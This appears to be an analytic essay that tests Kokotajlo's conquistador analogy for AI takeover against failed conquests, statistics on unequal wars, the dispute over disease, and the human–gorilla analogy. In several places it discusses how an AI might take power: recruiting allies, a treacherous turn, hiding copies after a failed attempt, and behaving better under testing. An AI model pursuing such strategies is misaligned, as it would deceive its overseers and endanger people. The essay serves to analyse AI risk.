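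In comments on the essay, Kokotajlo said he was answering an argument he had heard from several people, among them Katja Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. A conqueror would therefore have to start out as something like China or the United States, or else grow much faster than everyone else for a while. In one version of the argument, China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human. A lot depends on whether the argument is right. Kokotajlo later pointed to Carlsmith's 2021 report, which gave only a 40 percent chance that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity even after it had done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

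### Four lessons

Kokotajlo thinks the conquests show that a small force can occasionally take over a large part of the world even if it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, only slightly better technology and cunning than its opponents, and very little knowledge of the place it is invading. Its members can also be at odds with one another, as Pizarro's were when they fought a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru.

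Kokotajlo applies each point to AI. Better software for flying drones, aiming missile defenses, breaking into computers and writing propaganda could give an AI enough of an advantage without new physical technology. The AI would only need to be about as cunning relative to its enemies as Cortés was relative to his, which doesn't require unlimited powers of persuasion. It could start out knowing little if it learned quickly. He also thinks AIs could compete fiercely with each other and still displace people, although rivalry among AIs could equally well help people.

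Kokotajlo attributes the victories to technology combined with strategic and diplomatic skill. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He also doubts that one small corner of Europe happened to produce so many brilliant commanders at once. He guesses that the conquerors had experience of this kind of venture and the people they attacked did not.

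The thought experiment removes more than skill, however. The 500 warriors would have had no ships bringing more men and powder, and no distant king in whose name to make promises. Kokotajlo himself says that the claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing. So even if the warriors would have failed, a lack of cunning may not have been the reason.

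He adds that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with less in their favor. That follows only if their technology was no better than he thinks. If cunning explains less of their success, technology probably explains more, and Townsend thinks the gap in technology was large. When someone made a similar point about armor, Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for the local cloth kind, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that they were nearly wiped out several times. This is a fair reply to the claim that the Spaniards were invulnerable, but it doesn't address their horses and ships.

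His cases also don't quite fit the second lesson, because none of them shows someone with only a small technological edge conquering an empire. Cortés and Pizarro had a large edge over the empires they brought down, while Albuquerque, whose edge was smaller, took only ports.

### Growing by recruitment

The more original part of the argument is about how a small force grows. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror offers a better "Schelling point" than rival claimants do, meaning an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. The conqueror doesn't have to beat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without a fight.

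Cortés sailed with about 450 men, and about two years later he besieged Tenochtitlan alongside at least 60,000 native allies. His force had doubled a bit more than seven times. By then the two sides may have been of comparable size, so the view Kokotajlo opposes was roughly right about the last battle. That view also allows for a conqueror who grows much faster than everyone else. Kokotajlo adds a way to grow fast that requires no factories and no sudden leap in the conqueror's own abilities.

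A simple model shows why a modest edge can have such a large effect. Suppose a contender must grow a thousandfold to win, each round it wins doubles its strength, and a single loss destroys it. Ten doublings multiply its strength by 1,024, so it has to win ten rounds in a row. If its chance of winning each round is *p*, its chance of winning all ten is *p* to the tenth power.

| Chance of winning each round | Chance of growing a thousandfold (10 rounds) | Chance of growing a millionfold (20 rounds) |
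|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

At even odds, a contender with a thousandth of the strength it needs succeeds about once in a thousand tries. Its chances then depend entirely on its starting size, much as the opposing view would predict. At 99 percent, starting size hardly matters, and a contender that has to grow a thousand times more than another succeeds almost as often. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk compared this to wealth, saying that the richest people are not a million times cleverer or harder-working than average, but are good enough to stay in charge of an enterprise that can grow as large as the world economy allows.

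Small risks compound in the same way. A general might accept a 10 percent risk of ruin in one battle, but over ten battles he would probably be ruined. Cortés took bigger risks than that. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed him in September 1519. Cortés later lost most of his men on the causeway, and Hassig thinks the siege would probably have turned against him if it had lasted a few weeks longer. If we give Cortés even odds in each of these three crises and assume he was certain to win everything else, he had one chance in eight of succeeding. But if six independent expeditions each had one chance in eight, at least one would succeed about 55 percent of the time. It is therefore consistent to agree with Hassig that Cortés was lucky and with Townsend that some Spaniard was going to win.

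The model is too harsh in treating every defeat as fatal. Suppose instead that a defeat halves the contender's strength, and that the contender is eliminated only when it falls to a quarter of its starting strength. A 60 percent chance of winning each round then gives it a 56 percent chance of growing a thousandfold, compared with less than 1 percent if every defeat were fatal. Cortés survived the summer of 1520 because Tlaxcala took him in. An AI that could hide copies of itself might also survive a failed attempt to take power, unless the attempt frightened people into joining forces against it.

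The rounds may not be independent either. If the same hidden advantage decides every battle, a contender that has won three times probably has it and will probably keep winning. Suppose half of all contenders have a 99 percent chance of winning each round and the other half have a 50 percent chance. About 45 percent of contenders would win all ten rounds, nearly all of them from the stronger half. If every contender instead had the average chance of about 75 percent in each round, and the rounds were independent, only about 5 percent would win all ten. When opponents learn, a contender's chance of winning can fall from round to round. A contender that starts at 99 percent and loses five percentage points each round would win all ten only about 6 percent of the time.

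Nobody knows which of these numbers would apply to an AI. The arithmetic shows that a small contender could win, but not that one probably would.

It also counts a growing coalition's strength as the leader's own. Cortés's side had grown more than a hundredfold, but if native leaders commanded most of it, as Hassig suspects, his control had not grown as much. The Spaniards came to dominate their allies only later, as more Spaniards arrived.

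Growth by conquest has had limits. People discussing the talk asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has ever ruled the whole world. One of them had noticed that large premodern empires seemed to stop at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, soon split in a war of succession. Kokotajlo answered that conquest usually strengthens the conqueror, but that distance, language and weakening loyalty make a large empire harder to hold. An AI might have less trouble with some of these difficulties, since it could speak every language and would not die and leave quarreling heirs. But the history of empires can't settle whether thousands of copies of an AI would stay loyal to a common purpose.

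### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, objected in the comments on the essay that disease, not technology or strategy, had destroyed the American empires. He believed that most historians agreed, and cited Jared Diamond, Charles Mann and Alfred Crosby. As a test, he pointed to Africa, most of which Europeans failed to conquer until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. He thought this was because Africans, unlike Native Americans, had immunity to Old World diseases.

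Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without any help from an epidemic, and that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 percent, the Spaniards would still have beaten opponents a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand times. Barnett rejected this arithmetic. He thought a society that loses 90 percent of its people hardly exists any more, because its chain of command collapses, and he could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90 percent of Spaniards had just died. As another reader put it, Kokotajlo assumed that losing 90 percent of the people meant losing about 90 percent of the power, while Barnett thought it meant losing something like 99.9 percent.

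Kokotajlo partly conceded and added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." Then, before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of the two conquests, he published a list of predictions. He was 80 percent confident, for example, that he would come to give Cortés more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the epidemic. After reading Prescott, he decided the chance was definitely above 10 percent and possibly above 50. He withdrew the caveat after reading what he called "three giant history books", and said his original claims had been correct.

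Kokotajlo was probably more right than Barnett about disease, at least in Mexico. Tlaxcala allied with Cortés a year before smallpox reached the area, and the epidemic killed people on both sides. Hassig estimates that about 40 percent of the population died within a year, which is terrible but far below 90 percent. Malaria killed Europeans in Africa and sleeping sickness killed their horses, so their failure there is weak evidence of what would have happened if the local people had been the ones dying. But Kokotajlo discounted the epidemic partly because he believed Cortés had already ruled all Mexico for several months before it came. That claim comes from Cortés himself, and Townsend gives good reasons to doubt it.

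The caveat doesn't depend on disease, because chaos has other causes and each conqueror found a quarrel already under way. Kokotajlo's best answer is that such divisions are common, so an outsider rarely has to wait long for one. They seem common today too. This makes the condition easy to meet, but it also means the conquerors' own abilities deserve less credit for the conquests.

Barnett fully accepted that small groups with fairly slight advantages can take over large areas, but he denied that slight advantages are often enough by themselves. This distinction matters more than the epidemic. Kokotajlo wrote only that such takeovers are "occasionally possible", which supports the first claim, but anyone who expects a smarter AI to win needs something closer to the claim Barnett denied. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, Barnett suggested that if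 disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded, people should worry less about cunning and more about an AI that uses pandemics as a weapon.

### The Aztecs facing guns

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead use the Aztecs to illustrate how unfamiliar a superintelligence's weapons might be. They guess that it would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and compare this to "the Aztecs facing down guns" (quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*). Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, describes their example of an Aztec warrior who has no way of understanding that a stick pointed at him can kill him.

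Kokotajlo argues that an AI could win without any astonishing weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would probably have one, and that our failure to imagine it is no reason to feel safe. According to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they consider it an "easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard one to predict how, much as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without predicting its moves.

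Johnson finds the vagueness about how we would die unpersuasive. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument on this point, since a weaker player can't list the moves that will beat him. But we are confident that a chess program will win because we have watched such programs win under rules that give both sides equal pieces. In the Aztec comparison, one side has guns from the start. The comparison illustrates what happens when one group has much better technology than another, but leaves open whether an AI could get that far ahead before anyone stopped it.

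The Aztecs lost because they couldn't make guns or match them, not because guns baffled them. They adapted to guns within months. Surprise mattered far more in the Spanish victory over the Inca at Cajamarca, but even there it lasted only an afternoon. If anything, this makes the comparison with AI more worrying, since working out what an AI's weapon does might not help people much.

The two arguments overlap. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website, argues that strong superiority in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cites groups of people who exploited relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning. To support that claim, Yudkowsky and Soares need the kind of history Kokotajlo uses, and they face the same difficulties with it.

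### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo's argument depends on intelligence substituting for experience. He admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". In the comments he went further, saying he thought an AI as far above our best minds as they are above average people could take over, because the difference between the conquerors and their victims was surely smaller than that. But as far as anyone can tell, the conquerors were no more intelligent than their victims. Their success is evidence about the effects of tools and experience, and Kokotajlo is guessing how much intelligence would have the same effects.

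The guess has some basis, since good reasoning can partly replace experience, and a modern AI has learned from written accounts of more conquests than any conqueror ever saw. But its opponents can read those accounts too. Atahualpa walked into Pizarro's trap apparently knowing nothing of what had happened to Moctezuma. Kokotajlo himself contrasts this with Japan in the 1850s, whose government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese visitors and knew that an American fleet was coming. He suspects this knowledge helped Japan keep its independence, though he thinks other causes may have mattered more.

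An AI would also start without the equivalent of the horses and steel that Cortés brought, because it would have only the tools its owners connected it to. Kokotajlo's examples of modern equivalents include a rifle sight that lets the gun fire only when the bullet will hit. Such a sight might well win battles, but someone would have to manufacture it and supply it to soldiers.

Kokotajlo's point about allies applies better to AI. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The advisers can gain power this way without anyone surrendering to them, because people only have to want an advantage over their rivals, as the Tlaxcalans did. Kokotajlo also sees the conquests as precedents for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. He notes that all three conquerors gained from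 claiming to speak for a great power that would soon send more men. He suggests that an AI could similarly claim that every later AI would give the same advice, so people might as well come to terms with this one.

The Tlaxcalans may have had good reason to ally with the Spaniards. They were losing a war, and after the conquest the Spaniards treated them better than they treated other native peoples. If people can know an ally is dangerous and still find the alliance worthwhile, warning them about AI may not be enough to stop them from relying on it. The argument is therefore stronger if the Tlaxcalans chose sensibly than if they were fooled.

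A sufficiently powerful AI might not need allies. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay on historical analogies for AI, discusses Cortés alongside the British colonization of Australia, where a much stronger society gradually took the land from small, scattered communities and disregarded their wishes. The Australian case illustrates what can happen once one side has a large advantage, but it doesn't address Kokotajlo's question of how a party that starts with almost nothing could gain one.

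The largest difference between Cortés and an AI is where they start. Cortés had a base across the sea that no Aztec could attack. An AI runs on computers inside the society it would have to overpower, and people there own the buildings and supply the electricity. This is more like the Spaniards' position as guests in Tenochtitlan, where they depended on their hosts for food. Starting inside also has advantages. An AI doesn't have to fight its way in, and it already knows the languages and laws, so it would hardly need Kokotajlo's third lesson, about conquering in ignorance. People may also come to depend on it so heavily that they are reluctant to turn it off.

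But developers also know more about an AI than Moctezuma knew about the Spaniards, whom he had to judge from paintings and messengers' reports. Developers can copy an AI, put the copies through thousands of tests and observe what they do, although an AI that recognized it was being tested might behave better than it otherwise would.

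## Unequal contests that went the other way

Kokotajlo already knew about Cortés and Pizarro when he began his essay. He said in his talk that he had expected them to be part of a general trend, so he searched online for twenty minutes and found Albuquerque. But a search for successful conquerors can't show how many captains set out with the same horses and steel and returned with nothing or never returned.

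Three successes show that a small force can sometimes bring down a much larger opponent, but we can't tell how often without knowing the number of attempts. Three wins in six attempts would be a success rate of 50 percent, while three in sixty would be 5 percent. Looking only at the winners also makes whatever they had in common look like the cause of victory, even if the losers had it too.

When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas. This defense is partly reasonable, since we can't tell whether an expedition that never found an empire could have beaten one. But some of the men who failed were veterans of the famous conquests, and others met an enemy they couldn't beat.

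### Veterans who failed

Hernando de Soto rode with Pizarro at Cajamarca and grew rich on Atahualpa's ransom. In 1539 he took more than 600 men into what is now the southeastern United States, looking for an empire as rich as Peru. He died beside the Mississippi three years later, and about half of his men survived. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast, had marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four eventually reached Mexico.

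Pedro de Alvarado, whose massacre had set off the revolt in Tenochtitlan, tried to seize the northern Inca empire in 1534. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, describes the attempt. Alvarado crossed the snowbound Andes of Ecuador, with terrible harm to the native people he had forced to come with him. On the far side he found that Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had already founded a Spanish town at Quito, and he went back to Guatemala. Most histories of the conquest of Peru mention this only in passing. According to Dyck, histories of Latin America also tend to skip or skim the Welsers of Augsburg, German bankers who governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556 and then lost it.

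These failures are little evidence of whether native armies could resist, since another Spaniard blocked Alvarado and the others found no empire to seize. But they do weaken Kokotajlo's theory that experience made the difference, because De Soto and Alvarado had as much experience of overthrowing empires as anyone alive. They lacked another rich, centralized state divided by internal conflict, because Pizarro had already conquered the last one.

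The Mapuche of southern Chile had no capital or emperor for the Spaniards to capture. They lived in scattered communities and chose war leaders when they needed them. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into their land, where a Mapuche force killed him in 1553. Its leader, Lautaro, had learned about horses as Valdivia's groom, and the Mapuche soon had their own cavalry. They killed another governor in 1598 and over the next few years drove the Spaniards out of seven towns south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean republic occupied their land in the late nineteenth century. Old World diseases killed many Mapuche too, so an epidemic alone did not guarantee a Spanish victory.

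Vergara and Quiroz observe in *Extending Conquest History* (2024) that scholars have concentrated on a few famous conquerors and the centers of the Aztec and Inca empires. Anyone who takes cases from that literature will tend to pick places where conquest worked.

Portugal's worst defeat came in Morocco, against an army with many guns. In 1578 King Sebastian landed with roughly 20,000 men to restore a deposed sultan, so he had a local quarrel to exploit, as Cortés had. Near Ksar el-Kebir, the reigning sultan's larger army surrounded him. Sebastian died along with about 8,000 of his men, and the Moroccans captured nearly all the rest. He left no heir, and within three years the king of Spain had taken the Portuguese throne.

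### The edges of Africa and Asia

Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* argues that the deference he sees in the Portuguese was normal for Europeans before the Industrial Revolution. As StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* summarizes his account, European states built notable land empires only in the Americas between about 1500 and 1800. In Africa and Asia, disease and the military and political skill of the local people mostly confined them to small footholds on the coast.

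In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the mouth of the Pearl River. In the 1680s the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, lost, and had to pay an indemnity and ask the emperor's pardon. Europeans could seize islands off Africa with ships and cannon, but their attempts to conquer the mainland almost always failed. The main exception was part of Angola, where the Portuguese took one side in an African war.

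In a 2020 review of Sharman's book, the political scientist I. William Zartman finds the case against the military revolution persuasive but complains that Sharman offers no alternative explanation. Sharman suggests at one point that European conquests may have been a coincidence and at another that culture largely shaped them. Zartman thinks the best candidate is Sharman's own material on how Europeans bargained with lesser rulers.

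Bengal is a harder case for Sharman. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 East India Company troops beat a far larger army after arranging for one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold back. The Company then used Bengal's taxes and loans from Indian bankers to pay for further wars, and by 1799 it had overthrown the kingdom of Mysore. A small force had again grown by using local allies and money, this time on the Asian mainland and without the help of an epidemic. But the Company had been trading in India for about 150 years before Plassey, and it succeeded only once the Mughal Empire was breaking up. Kokotajlo can fairly claim the case as a fourth precedent, but he starts from the moment an opening appears, which leaves out the long wait before it.

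### When the gap was wider

In the nineteenth century, Europeans had steamships and later machine guns, which gave them a larger advantage in weapons than Cortés had. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain sent some 20,000 soldiers and sailors to fight an empire of about 400 million people. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer with a shallow draft, could go up rivers against the wind. Near Canton in January 1841, it and other British ships destroyed a squadron of war junks without losing a man. The following year the fleet went up the Yangtze and blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing, and the Chinese government made peace. Britain took Hong Kong, a large payment and access to five ports, but did not try to govern China.

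In September 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats faced some 50,000 followers of the Mahdist state. The army killed more than 10,000 of the Sudanese and lost about 50 dead. Yet the same movement had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883 and taken Khartoum two years later. Before the British went back, they spent much of two years building a railway across the desert to supply their troops.

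In two other battles, the better-equipped or better-financed European army lost. At Isandlwana in January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus, most of them fighting with spears, overran a camp of some 1,700 British and colonial troops with modern rifles and killed more than 1,300. The British commander had split his force and left the camp unfortified. At Adwa in March 1896, the Ethiopian emperor Menelik led perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with firearms, against an Italian army of about 15,000. He had spent years buying rifles from Europeans, including the Italians. His army killed about 6,000 of the invaders.

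The aftermaths differed more than the battles did. Britain sent reinforcements to Zululand and had burned the Zulu capital by July 1879. Italy's government fell after Adwa, and Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence the same year. It did not invade again until 1935, when it had aircraft and poison gas. The Zulus had caught a careless enemy and could not expect to do it again, whereas the Ethiopians had closed much of the gap in weapons. A second Italian attempt would therefore have been very expensive, and Italy didn't need Ethiopia.

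The political scientist Stephen Biddle explains in *Military Power* (2004) why better weapons rarely decide a battle alone. Firepower since 1900, he argues, has been so lethal that troops survive only by avoiding exposure to it. They spread out, use the terrain for cover, advance in small groups while others pin the enemy down, and keep reserves far behind the front. An army that can do all this will hold up surprisingly well against superior weapons. Without these skills, its losses will grow with each improvement in the enemy's firepower. The Mahdists at Omdurman attacked across open ground in daylight, which was one of the worst ways to approach machine guns.

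Biddle tested this on battles where equipment did not predict the outcome. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines in France after more than three years of deadlock, using new infantry and artillery methods but no decisive new weapon. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, three British armored divisions attacked in Normandy after an enormous aerial bombardment. They gained a few miles and then stalled against a deep German defense.

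His findings are evidence against the idea that an AI would win simply by designing a better weapon. They are less comforting about an AI that plans well, since what mattered in 1918 was a clever way of using ordinary weapons. But German officers had to retrain whole divisions over a winter before the army could fight this way, and an AI that relied on human soldiers would have to do something similar.

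### Two centuries of unequal wars

Individual battles can be cherry-picked, just as individual conquests can. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) tried to avoid this by examining every war since 1800 in a standard academic database. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which that side was still at least five times as strong. On this measure, the United States was about 49 times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965.

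Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* covers 200 wars. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its share of victories fell steadily over time.

| Period | Wars the stronger side won | Wars with mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The last column, from the 2001 article, contains his explanation. A side using a "direct" strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory, while a side using an "indirect" strategy tries to break the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians, putting them in camps or bombing them. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the advantage in strength, and the stronger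 side won 76 percent of these wars. When the approaches differ, the war drags on and the stronger side's public or elite loses patience. The weaker side won 63 percent of these wars, which lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 for the others.

In Vietnam, for example, American troops almost always destroyed the regular North Vietnamese units that stood and fought them, so the North moved more of its effort into the guerrilla war in the South.

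Strategy probably matters, but it can't explain most of the trend. If the stronger side had always won 76 percent of the matched wars and 37 percent of the mismatched ones, the spread of mismatched wars would have lowered its overall win rate from about 74 percent to 67 percent. It actually fell by almost 40 points. Arreguín-Toft's percentages also imply that he found only about 22 mismatched wars in two centuries. And weaker sides can't choose guerrilla warfare freely, because they need sanctuary, such as mountains or a friendly border, and a population that will feed and hide them. A side with those assets might do well whatever strategy it chose. Other writers attribute the trend to nationalism or the spread of modern small arms.

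Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. In most of these wars, the weaker side "won" by surviving until a foreign army gave up, without marching on the foreign power's capital. The figures are therefore much better evidence that people can resist a stronger power than that a weak party can take over a strong one, which is what Kokotajlo needs to show.

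His measure also leaves out technology. It would rate China as far stronger than Britain in the First Opium War, which Britain won. Someone who expects an AI to win through better technology can reasonably answer that Arreguín-Toft measured the wrong kind of strength. His results count more against the view that an AI would win by sheer numbers of AI workers and machines, since after 1950 the side with a fivefold advantage in mass won no more than half the time.

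### What separated the outcomes

Technology came close to deciding a contest only when the gap was very wide. The *Nemesis* could easily sink war junks, but horses and swords gave the Spaniards in Chile only a limited advantage, and the Mapuche found ways to counter it. Even at Isandlwana, where the gap was wide, one commander's carelessness was enough for the British to lose that battle.

Time also mattered, because the weaker side can catch up. Dyck mentions that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, but they had only a few years before the Spaniards firmly controlled the main cities, whereas the Mapuche had decades. Menelik could buy arms on an open market, and rival Europeans along the coast were willing to sell to him. An AI that kept inventing new weapons might never give its opponents the decades that the Mapuche had. But its opponents would start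 with factories and engineers, and might well be able to copy a design once they had seen it.

Cortés, Pizarro and the East India Company all needed divided opponents. But division was not sufficient, as Sebastian's defeat in Morocco showed, and a people with no central government could be harder to conquer than a united empire. Pizarro controlled the Inca state by holding its emperor captive. The Mapuche had no single ruler to capture, so the Spaniards had to defeat one community after another, and do so again when they rebelled. A modern society has some of both features, because its government has a center but its people and much of its equipment are spread out.

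The stronger side's aims may be the most important condition for AI. Andrew Mack argued in a 1975 article that big states lose small wars because they have less at stake than opponents who are fighting to survive. Arreguín-Toft, who treats this as the main rival to his own explanation, objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as the United States did in Vietnam. But he agrees that impatience at home ends many wars. Italy gave up on Ethiopia in 1896 partly for this reason, and Britain stopped in China once it had the trade it wanted.

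A hostile AI might have no home to return to, no voters to tire of the war, and no restraint. Arreguín-Toft says guerrilla warfare depends on the enemy's restraint, because guerrillas leave their families and farms in the enemy's hands. After the British took Bloemfontein in March 1900, the Boer commanders in South Africa were closely divided over whether to keep fighting, and their trust in British decency persuaded them to continue. The British put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and won the war. Russia subdued the Chechens in 1859, after nearly thirty years, by cutting down the forests that hid them. Weaker sides may have won more often since 1950 in large part because stronger sides accepted limits on what they would do, and nobody can count on an AI to accept them.

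### Whether to argue by analogy at all

Some people think it is a mistake to argue from analogies like these. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the EA Forum, sets out the logical form: if one thing has a certain consequence, and a second thing is sufficiently similar in the relevant ways, then the second has that consequence too. One such argument would be that cigarettes and AI might both do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. The difficulty is in deciding which similarities are relevant. Cortés started small, as an AI would, but unlike an AI he had a king, a fleet and a human brain.

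Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, complained in 2024 that people choose AI analogies to suit the impression they want to give. A researcher had compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee that might tear off its keeper's face, and Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He agreed that analogies can illustrate an idea, and he accepted historical cases as evidence if someone looks for all the relevant examples and works out how often each outcome occurred. Otherwise, he wanted people to argue directly about how AI systems will work.

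Kokotajlo's use of the conquests fails Barnett's test, and Arreguín-Toft's wars come much closer to passing it. But someone still has to decide what belongs on a complete list. Wars between unequal states, small expeditions against empires and first encounters between distant societies would each give a different success rate, and an AI doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories. Barnett called his own expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader told him this was no firmer than an analogy, because nobody could inspect the reasoning behind his intuition, whereas people can at least see what an analogy rests on. That seems right about forecasts of systems that don't exist yet, but Barnett has the better case wherever researchers can test an actual system.

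The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky reasoned from general ideas about intelligence and self-improvement. Hanson replied that nobody had checked those ideas against familiar cases, and he preferred theories that economists had already tested on the growth of farming, industry and computing. In those cases, innovators buy most of what they need from other people and their ideas spread, so they seldom get far ahead of everyone else. He discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose California laboratory set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The laboratory demonstrated the mouse and linked documents in 1968, many years before most people saw either, but it never dominated even the computer industry.

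Yudkowsky answered that every case in Hanson's record involved human brains of much the same design, so the record could not show what happens when the thinking itself improves. This is a serious reply, but it also applies to Cortés, so anyone who uses it to dismiss Engelbart has to give up the conquests as evidence about intelligence too.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace restates the standard argument for catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. A large corporation can do things far beyond any individual, so by the same reasoning corporations should be expected to take control of the future. They cause real problems, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Grace admits that this may be because corporations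 consist of people who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. But then, she says, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention those reasons and show that they don't protect us from AI as well.

This demand is fair, and defenders can partly meet it. A corporation can do more work than any one person, but on a problem too hard for every human it may be no better than its best employee. Grace herself gives an example from mathematics in a footnote. If some people can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, society as a whole can't solve a ten either, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass all of society. A corporation also needs the cooperation of its staff, who can quit or talk to the police, while copies of an AI might do neither.

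The East India Company is an example of a corporation that did conquer. It started as a few traders asking permission to use a port, and by the 1850s it governed most of India with an army of more than 200,000, the great majority of them Indians. Its rule ended in 1858, when the British state, a larger power, took over its territories after a huge rebellion. Corporations stay within bounds today at least partly because states are stronger, and that protection would apply to AI only while states remained stronger than the AI.

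Kokotajlo can answer most of these objections by pointing out that he set out to refute a rule, that nobody can take over without first having more power than everyone else combined. One real exception refutes that rule, however many other expeditions failed. Choosing cases for their success doesn't weaken his argument either, because any exception to the rule would have to be a success.

The answer rebuts the rule as he states it, at least for single regions, since none of the conquerors it cites took over the whole world. It doesn't help us estimate the odds, which were what Barnett disputed. For that we would need the failures as well as the successes, and some way of judging which of them an AI would resemble.

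## Whether intelligence or culture put humans above other animals

Besides the conquests, people who expect a smarter AI to overpower us cite an analogy between species, in which AI would be to humans as humans are to gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. The name refers to the ancestors of today's gorillas, which about ten million years ago happened to give rise to the lineage that became human (Campanella 2024, *Which AI Risks Matter?*). Humans and gorillas still share almost 98 percent of their genes. According to The Next Web, Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

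Yudkowsky and Soares call the opening chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Humanity's Special Power", by which they mean intelligence. Yudkowsky has long stressed that little had to change to produce it. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts in much the same arrangement. He argues that if this difference was enough to give one species control over the fate of the others, a machine that improved on the human brain by a similar margin might gain similar control over us.

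But humans and apes are only one pair of species, and other pairs, such as Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, point the other way. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and still get killed by them, despite presumably being smarter. If power rose steadily with intelligence, the most intelligent animal in each forest would dominate it, and none does. So humans seem more likely to have crossed some threshold than to have gained power steadily as their intelligence grew. What the analogy implies about AI depends on what that threshold was.

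### Alice, Bob and the long wait

Many people who study human evolution think cumulative culture put humans above other animals. Cumulative culture is the knowledge, tools and institutions that build up over generations because people learn from one another. Other animals have traditions too, but these rarely build up. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes a "ratchet effect", in which people keep earlier improvements and build on them, until they can do things no one person could have invented.

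Grace illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age and might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American of the twenty-first century and can have drinks shipped from overseas. Other people's intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys. He also benefits from banks and instant messaging, whereas the most coordination Alice sees may be an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace says that human-level intelligence by itself achieves a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes", and she concludes that an AI merely as smart as a person, with nothing else to draw on, would have about as much power as Alice.

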